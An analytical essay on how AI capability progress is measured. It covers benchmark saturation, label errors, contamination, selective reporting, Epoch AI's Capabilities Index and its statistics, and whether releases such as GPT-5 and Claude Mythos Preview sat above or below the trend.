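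A saturated benchmark can make progress seem to have stopped, or make the leading companies seem equal. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. But their scientific reasoning scores spanned 9.1 points.

Models were already near the maximum score on MMLU and HumanEval before GPT-5 came out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, and the small model o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval. After GPT-4, only 14 points were left to gain on MMLU, so GPT-5 could not have repeated the earlier jump of 42 points however good it was. This is a more serious problem for Wilkins's argument than his choice of scale.

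The real ceiling is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain such errors. A model that gave the true answer every time might therefore score 93 or 94%, which is about what o3 already scored. Wrong official answers also distort the share of errors removed. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that goes from 90% to 95% may have eliminated all of its real errors, even though its measured errors fell only by half.

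Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid, according to the website LabIndex, but the best models now score 96%. Fewer questions may be flawed than Epoch AI thought, or the models may match the official answers to some of the flawed ones, either by luck or because they have seen those answers before.

The last possibility is contamination, where test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. There is good evidence of it for SWE-bench. Margondai and colleagues report that models given only the description of a bug can often name the file that contains it, and that they do so far more often for the software projects in the benchmark than for other projects. That suggests they remember the projects. Contamination is a particular problem when comparing generations, because the test has had more time to get into the newer model's training data.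 GPQA, for example, was created after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out but before GPT-5 was trained.

Fresh or secret questions are the best protection against memorized answers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new at the time, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Artificial Analysis now gives private test material 40% of the weight in its index, twice as much as before.

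### Which scores developers publish

Most scores available at a launch come from the developer, and independent checks take weeks or months, as Amin notes. To test whether companies inflate their GPQA Diamond scores, Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

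With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test could easily miss a small exaggeration in any one model's score. But the published scores averaged only about 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's. Even Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick, released in the same launch as the misleading arena result, was within the margin of error. The companies seem to have reported honestly, at least on this benchmark.

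Developers still choose which results to show. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one and its developer tests both on 20 unrelated benchmarks. The chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement is about 40%. Real models also have different strengths and weaknesses, which gives developers more to choose from. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 19 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. It scored 4 points lower on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, and its rating on a version of GDPval also fell (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives all three results). Depending on which of these results it included, an accurate announcement could have made the new model look much better than the old one or worse.

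### The same effort, tools and cost

Epoch AI's results list Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times on GPQA Diamond, with scores of 66%, 77% and 80%. The model probably had more time to think in the higher-scoring runs. That 14-point spread is much larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, so comparing one model's quick answers with another's long deliberation could greatly overstate or understate the difference between them.

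GPT-5 had four effort settings at launch. The highest used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). GPT-5 scored 68 on Artificial Analysis' combined index at the highest setting and 44 at the lowest. It used 82 million tokens to complete the tests at the highest setting, while o3 used 50 million. At the next setting down, GPT-5 scored about the same as o3. Some of GPT-5's lead over o3 may therefore have come from longer thinking.

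A model's score also depends on its tools. On tasks such as fixing software, a model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it open files, run code and try again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores collected by different testers generally come from different scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found the set-up made a much bigger difference than the model version on some tasks. In the paper's own audit of academic papers, only 21% of those testing reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on.

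Two models can be compared fairly in more than one way. Running both with identical settings helps isolate the effect of the new model. Running each with its own best settings shows how much the best achievable score has improved. A customer with a budget would rather know what score each model can reach for the same money, or what a given score costs.

A release with an unremarkable top score can still be a large improvement in cost. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026. Its best version, Sol, scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 55 for GPT-5.5 and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which still had the highest score. The Decoder put Sol's cost at $1.04 per task, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that Sol cost about a third as much as Fable 5. All three GPT-5.6 models also improved on GPT-5.5's combinations of score and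 cost (Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026)). People who could already afford Fable 5 gained no new ability from GPT-5.6, but someone running thousands of tasks a day could now get nearly the same results for much less money.

GPT-6 Astra's advantages depend on which model one compares it with. In September it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest score but cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable. It scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 60% more per task. Time can matter as much as money. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol, and Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

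Some releases show a large gain without more computation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 77.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from its predecessor's 31.1%. It used roughly as many tokens as before on Artificial Analysis' index, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* took this as a sign that the model itself had improved. In log-odds, the gain on the puzzles is 2.0, about the same as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on MMLU, although Google raised the version number by only 0.1.

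### Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

In response to disappointment over GPT-5, Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It could not use the same benchmarks for both steps, because most tests on which GPT-3 had useful scores were saturated by 2025, and GPT-3 had no useful scores on the harder tests that replaced them. Epoch AI therefore looked for widely cited benchmarks from each period that the older model had struggled with. For GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME exam, and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

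Epoch AI had no results on these three tests for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, so it used later versions as the baseline. For GPQA Diamond and MATH it used the June 2023 version, a minor update, and for the mock AIME it had to use GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, a more substantial one. A stronger baseline model makes the later gain look smaller, so Epoch AI regards its figures as a loose lower bound. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the June 2023 version scored 31% and the April 2024 version 47%, so starting from the later one would cut GPT-5's gain from 54 points to 38.

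The table lists Wilkins's two examples along with GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The GPQA Diamond scores are from Epoch AI, and the SWE-bench Verified comparison, between GPT-5 and GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, is from Obsolete.

| Step | Benchmark | Scores | Percentage points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | MMLU | 44% to 86% | 42 | 75% | 2.1 |
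| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | HumanEval | 0% to 67% | 67 | 67% | undefined |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | HumanEval | 67% to 93.4% | 26 | 80% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 31% to 85% | 54 | 78% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.8% to 65% | 62 | 64% | 4.2 |

On the mock AIME, GPT-5 reached 87% at medium effort, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025).

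Epoch AI concluded that both generations brought dramatic improvements on the benchmarks that mattered in their time. It acknowledged that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists, that choosing benchmarks was subjective, and that percentage points are an imperfect measure, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

A bigger limitation is that tests the older model struggled with, and that people were still using when the newer one arrived, are likely to show a large gain whatever the pace of progress. The method can show that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but not whether that gain was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the two comparisons use different tests. Few measures cover all three models. One is the length of tasks that a model can complete, which by Epoch AI's figures grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from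 GPT-4 to GPT-5.

That answers Wilkins. His benchmarks had no room for another large jump, and on tests that did have room, GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4. But it doesn't answer critics who were comparing GPT-5 with the models already available in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's scores for models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are relevant to that comparison on two benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. The score ranges cover different versions or settings of a model.

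| OpenAI model | Released | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 31% | no score |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 48–49% | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76–77% | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82% | 10% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 10–19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 25% |

On GPQA Diamond, 51 of the 54 points gained had come by o3. The result is similar in log-odds, where 2.3 of the total gain of 2.5 had come by o3. The biggest single jump came with o1, the first reasoning model. For someone who already had o3, GPT-5 was at most a modest step on this test. Peter Wildeford likewise wrote that GPT-5 was in basically the same range as rival companies' models, Gemini and Grok.

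GPT-5's improvement looks larger on FrontierMath, which was far from saturated. Its score was two and a half times o3's, but only 6 points above the best result for o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Artificial Analysis judged that GPT-5's gain over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 or from GPT-4o to o1.

Critics who called GPT-5 incremental were wrong if they were comparing it with GPT-4, but largely right if they meant o3, released less than four months earlier.

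## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

No single benchmark measures models well across the whole range from GPT-4 to the best models of 2025. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, but 1% on the mock AIME, where GPT-5 later reached 87%. GSM8K is too easy to show how good GPT-5 is, and GPT-4 scores so close to zero on the mock AIME that much weaker models get about the same score.

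The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to link such tests so that two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Their data set held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, takes other scores from independent leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for a group of mostly older tests.

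### From benchmark scores to capability

The index borrows from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α, which test designers call discrimination. Together they predict the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%. The log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The index therefore divides a model's gain in log-odds on a benchmark by α to estimate the gain in capability.

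The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If a test has 1,000 questions of roughly equal difficulty, it separates models sharply but only within a narrow range, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. If the questions run from easy to very hard, the test covers a wider range less precisely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

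| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point improvement in capability adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a program estimates them together. The original version started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which estimates the range of values that are plausible given the scores. For each model, it reports the average of those values and a 90% interval. It also estimates how noisy each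 benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks count for less.

The program knows nothing about release dates or computing power. If newer models come out higher, the reason is in their scores.

Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects for lucky guesses and known errors. On multiple-choice tests, it counts the score expected from random guessing as zero. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, so Epoch AI treats the highest achievable score as 100%. If a model has scores at several effort settings, Epoch AI uses only the best one. The index therefore shows what a model can do at its most expensive setting, and leaves out price and speed.

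### An example with two tests and three models

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both. The scores are invented.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | no score |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no score | 73% |

In log-odds, 27% is about −1, 73% is about 1 and 88% is about 2. On the easy test, B is 3 units above A. On the hard test, C is 2 units above B. If the two tests have the same slope, C is 5 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

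These units have no fixed size or starting point. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by four also leaves them unchanged, as long as the slopes are divided by four. Someone therefore has to choose two values by hand, as Celsius did for the freezing and boiling points of water. If A is set to 130 and C to 150, each original unit becomes 4 points and B gets 142.

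Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper's units, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. Epoch AI chose the anchors for convenience, so a score of 150 rather than 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The assumption that the slopes are equal matters more. Even with the anchors fixed, the example has five unknowns and only four scores, so we can't tell from the scores whether it's true. If the hard test is twice as steep as the easy one, C is only 1 unit above B, and B moves from 142 to 145 on the final scale. The step from A to B then grows from 12 points to 15 and the step from B to C shrinks from 8 to 5, so the slowdown looks much sharper with the same scores.

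The real index has far more overlap between tests, which lets Epoch AI estimate the slopes. But errors in those estimates would still stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, distorting measurements of the speed of progress.

### What the index shows for 2025

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a new record. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

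The uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points per year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the bent line beat a straight one 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the penalty for extra parameters.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already reported a similar bend, also in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Both analyses use much the same scores, so this is not independent confirmation. In the paper's tests on simulated data with no acceleration, its detection method still reported one 38% of the time on average, so a bend is a reason to look further but is weak evidence on its own.

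The April 2024 date is also odd because it is five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Even the late end of the 90% interval, 19 August, is before that release. The date may be this early because Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet. If capability scores jump, a line fitted this way has to start rising faster before the jump to reach the later models.

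In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI allowed for a jump by fitting separate straight lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for models without reasoning rises by 6.

The index rose by 12.4 points over 2025 itself, which neither pair of figures shows, and by 16.5 in 2024. In the same data, the record stood at 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025. Progress therefore slowed by this measure, but the full version of o1, which held the record at the end of 2024, came out only on 17 December. If OpenAI had released it three weeks later, the gains would have been about 10 points in 2024 and 18 in 2025. A comparison this sensitive to one release date isn't worth much, and a trend over several years is safer.

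### Eight curves and four measures

A single bend is only one of many shapes that faster progress could take. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale;
- a mathematics index, built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the mock AIME and results from the website MathArena;
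- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning tasks.

The candidate curves are listed below from slowest to fastest growth. In each, y is the score, t is time in years, and the program chooses the other values.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
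| Piecewise line | One line with at most one bend | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
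| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at a definite date |

A flexible curve can almost always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve to them and measured its error on later models. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure, which Epoch AI chose beforehand, was the average error over the following six months.

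More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, one used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used one value per day instead of one per release. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. They showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the trend for the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

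The agreement among three of the four measures is less persuasive than it sounds because the measures overlap. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME are inputs to both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the ECI now lists METR's time horizons as an input too. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of combining the scores, but it is much weaker evidence that three separate kinds of ability sped up.

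### Why a jump and a steeper line fit best

In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning was at 132.6 on 12 September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out, and its line for reasoning models began at 137.3. The difference of almost 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The records then rose in a nearly straight line for 21 months.

A smoothly accelerating curve doesn't fit that pattern well. It can't include a sudden jump, so it has to bend upwards to fit the first reasoning models. It then keeps getting steeper, while the actual scores rose at a steady rate. The reasoning split can include a one-time jump.

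It also had the benefit of hindsight. In the summer of 2024, few forecasters would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models. By 2026, forecasters knew where the break was likely to be, and the curve built with that knowledge did well.

Epoch AI also warns that the split between reasoning models and others is not clear-cut. Over the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power for each answer. The scores can't show which of these changes mattered most.

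Some evidence suggests that progress was already speeding up before o1. The 6 points a year for models without reasoning is an average over two very different periods. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus set a new record with only 126.5. A year after that, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6, still without a chain of thought. GPT-4's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way, and GPT-4 may have been far above the trend, which would make the following year look flat. Even so, a gain of 11 points in a year from models that didn't reason is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning explains the whole acceleration. A speedup before o1 would also help explain why the earlier analysis put the bend in April.

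### Why the fit does not give a future growth rate

On any one of the three accelerating measures, several of the other accelerating curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely.

Curves that agree closely over a short period can differ widely later. Suppose one rises by 14 points a year, and another has risen by 10t + 2t² points after t years. For the first two years they are never more than 2 points apart, which is about the uncertainty in a recent model's score. After five years, one has risen by 70 points and the other by 100. Testing their predictions six months ahead is unlikely to tell them apart.

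The reasoning split is also limited as a forecast because it describes a past change and doesn't show when the next might come. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive. Today's line could also prove too low if methods change again, or too high if computing power runs short.

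There was no clear break from the line by the end of the summer of 2026. In late August the line was at 165.0, and the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. That is below the line but inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction range of 161.7 to 170.5. Eleven weeks without a new record is also not unusual, since the gap after o1 lasted three and a half months.

### The WeirdML exception

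Epoch AI offers two explanations for the steady line on WeirdML V2. The first is that the test is unusually restrictive. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on work under those conditions. The second is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any change of pace would be hard to detect.

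WeirdML is an automatically graded programming test, so it belongs to the field in which models are supposed to have improved fastest. If the first explanation is correct and the unfamiliar format kept progress on WeirdML from speeding up, the faster gains on other tests may depend heavily on how closely those tests resemble the tasks used in training.

A straight line can fit best because the pace was constant or because there were too few early scores to show a change. We can't tell which from the study, so it is risky to rely on the conclusion that the pace was constant.

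### Whether a point means the same everywhere

Saying that progress became twice as fast requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements. Length and time have such scales, but nobody has found a natural unit for capability.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The size of a slope means nothing by itself, but a change in slope indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI also says that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI.

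This holds only if one accepts the logistic curve, because the curve determines which steps count as equal. If every point above 127, roughly where the record stood in April 2024, counted for half, all the models would keep their ranks, and a suitably altered formula would predict every benchmark score exactly as well as before. But the pace after the bend would fall from about 15 points a year to 7 or 8, which would eliminate the acceleration.

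The logistic curve is simple, test designers have used it for decades, and it fits the data fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that it explained about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Halving the points above 127 would be arbitrary. But a good fit shows that the formula predicts scores, and the altered formula would predict them too.

ECI points and task length are both reasonable measures of the speed-up, but the choice between them also changes how dramatic it looks. When the index was launched, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can handle. At that rate, gaining 8 points a year means that the time horizon triples each year, and gaining 15 points a year means that it grows eightfold.

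Changing the scale can turn an acceleration into steady progress or even a slowdown, but it can't change the order of the models. Seven models set a new ECI record in 2025, and they would have done so on any scale that preserved the ranking. The lack of a unit is therefore a serious problem for the claim that progress was "twice as fast", but it doesn't support the claim that progress stopped.

### Mathematics, code and everything else

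Even a perfect scale would measure only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI acknowledges that its three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The full ECI is broader, with benchmarks that include creative writing, image-based geography, research reports and freelance jobs. Epoch AI says it aims for a diverse set of tests that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its original set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

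Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. The mathematics index can show that a particular model is unusually good at mathematics. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, for instance, does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a general score of 160. But the indices can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than in other areas, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

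*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A single number hides such differences, and it also depends on how many tests of each kind are included. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without adding any new questions.

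### Benchmarks that follow the models

Researchers write new benchmarks because the best models have mastered the old ones, and they choose problems that are hard but not impossible for those models. Developers then try to do well on the new tests. Many of the benchmarks added to the index since 2024 involve long problems in mathematics or code, which reasoning models are best at. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the change in the tests.

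In principle, the formula accounts for this because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope separately. But it assumes that one kind of capability underlies all the scores. If newer tests measure a somewhat different mix of skills, the index will still be a single rising number, and models that are strong in the new mix will rise fastest.

Epoch AI accepts part of this criticism. It says that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that the index will then overestimate their models. To limit selective reporting, it runs some tests itself and uses leaderboards that publish every result. It also notes some evidence that developers of downloadable models train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

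A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, wanted proof that the method would still work once today's tests are saturated, and thought the obvious way to get it was to extend the series backwards with older benchmarks. Epoch AI added about a year of earlier models for its analysis of the April 2024 bend, and the rankings barely changed. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. These stable rankings are reassuring about the order of the models, but they don't show that the distances between them are right.

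A better check would use one fixed set of tasks that could distinguish between models throughout 2023–2026. Such tests are rare, which is why Epoch AI built the index. WeirdML V2 comes closer than most because its shallow slope lets it separate models over a wide range of capability. Its steady trend gives the objection some support, but it has too few early scores to show how much of the acceleration, if any, came from the tests.

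## Measuring one release against the trend

With a combined index, we can compare a new model with the pace of improvement before it as well as with the model it replaces. The trend residual is the difference between a model's score and the score that the earlier trend predicted for its release date. Calculating and interpreting it takes five steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the scores and release dates of earlier models. Its slope b is the pace, in points per year.
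2. Extend the line to the new model's release date and read off the predicted score.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one.
4. Compare the difference with the error band around the prediction.
5. Convert the difference into time: months ahead = 12 × residual / b.

The fourth step is the hardest. If earlier models typically miss the line by s points, the standard error of a prediction for date t is

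s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where n is the number of earlier models, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average date. The last term grows with distance from that average, so a short run of models gives a poor forecast for a year later. The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in the new model's own score.

Months are easier to interpret than index points. Stretching the whole scale by a fifth increases both the residual and the slope by a fifth, so the number of months stays the same. That number does change if the stretch affects only part of the scale.

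### Two Claude models released nine days apart

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its system card, the report on capabilities and safety that accompanies a release, described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. Anthropic scored both new models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI includes internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

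For the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its earlier leading models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Distance above the line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 5.8 points | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 1.0 point | 0.9 |

Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's lead to be within the error bars of the old trend. The trend line rises by only a third of a point in nine days, so it predicted almost the same score for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Someone who looked at only one of them would have concluded that nothing had changed at Anthropic if it was Opus 4.7, or seen a leap if it was Mythos Preview.

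Commentators gave several figures for the size of that leap. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart, a gain of 8 points in two months. At 13.6 points a year, that gain would take about seven months. Only two had passed, so the lead over the trend was about five months. The title's "over eight months" came instead from a ratio of slopes. Progress since the last model, measured in months, is always larger than the lead over the trend, and headline writers rarely specify which they mean.

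A single model five months ahead of a trend doesn't establish a faster trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the lead was most likely either a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. An increase like that brings future progress forward but is hard to repeat.

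Todd also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and might just have caught up. When an outside analyst converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview scored about 161, roughly on the trend for all developers. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches about 159 on that date, so the model was less than two months ahead of the trend. The conversion is rough, since the analyst had an AI model do it and at least one of the older scores didn't match the published one. Still, the two results are compatible, because Mythos Preview could be a large step for Anthropic while staying close to the trend for the whole field.

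### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

GPT-5 scored higher than the trend among models without reasoning would have predicted. Epoch AI lists seven such models that set records for their group between May 2024 and February 2025, from GPT-4o at 128.8 to GPT-4.5 at 137.6. A least-squares line through the seven scores rises by 10.4 points a year and reaches 141.9 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5's release date. GPT-5 scored 150, which is 8.1 points above the line, or about nine months ahead of it.

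All seven models lie within a point of that line, and the formula above gives a 90% band of only about 1.6 points either way. That band is too narrow, because the individual scores are much less certain than their close fit to the line suggests. GPT-4o's 90% interval, for example, runs from 124.2 to 130.7. Even so, a gap of 8 points is hard to explain as noise.

The choice of earlier models matters much more than the noise. The table compares GPT-5 with that line and with Epoch AI's two lines from September 2026.

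| Earlier trend | Points per year | Predicted for 7 August 2025 | GPT-5's residual | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, Epoch AI's full line | 6 | 138.0 | +12.0 | 24 |
| Models without reasoning, from May 2024 | 10.4 | 141.9 | +8.1 | 9 |
| Reasoning models | 14 | 149.9 | +0.1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most relevant for judging GPT-5 as a new release, because customers already had reasoning models. By that standard, GPT-5 was exactly on trend. The first two rows mostly measure what reasoning models had added by then, which came from o1 and o3 as well as GPT-5.

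Epoch AI fitted the line to data that included GPT-5 and later models, so the bottom row isn't a true forecast. GPT-5 is also one of the scale's two anchors, so its score has no error band of its own and the uncertainty appears in the other models' scores instead. The row supports only the weaker claim that GPT-5 fits the steady path reasoning models followed from late 2024 to the summer of 2026.

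Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had a much warmer reception. Epoch AI scored it at 154.0 in its 2025 data, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The trend line for reasoning models is at 153.9 on that date. The score and the line come from different editions of the data, so agreement to a tenth of a point is partly luck. Given that interval, Gemini 3 Pro could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to nearly four months ahead. The index scores don't justify calling one of these launches a disappointment and the other a triumph.

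GPT-4.5, by contrast, was behind. It scored about 6 points below the line for reasoning models, equivalent to five months of progress. But it scored about 2 points above Epoch AI's full line for models without reasoning, so it was a reasonably good model of that older kind, released after reasoning models had already passed it.

### Why steps look smaller when progress is faster

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

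At 15 points a year, a new leader that arrives seven weeks after the last one would score about 2 points higher. At 8 points a year, roughly the pace before the spring of 2024, one that arrives a year later would score 8 points higher. The typical step from one leader to the next could therefore shrink by three quarters while the pace of progress almost doubled.

A 2-point step is also hard to detect. Gemini 3 Pro's interval was almost 7 points wide, so the scores often can't show with any confidence that a new leader is better than the last.

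Steady progress would produce the 8-point step over a year. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead with a smaller step, beating it by only 0.3 points. A model can take first place by any margin, so time in the lead depends heavily on how many strong rivals there are and when they release their models, which makes it a better measure of competition than of progress.

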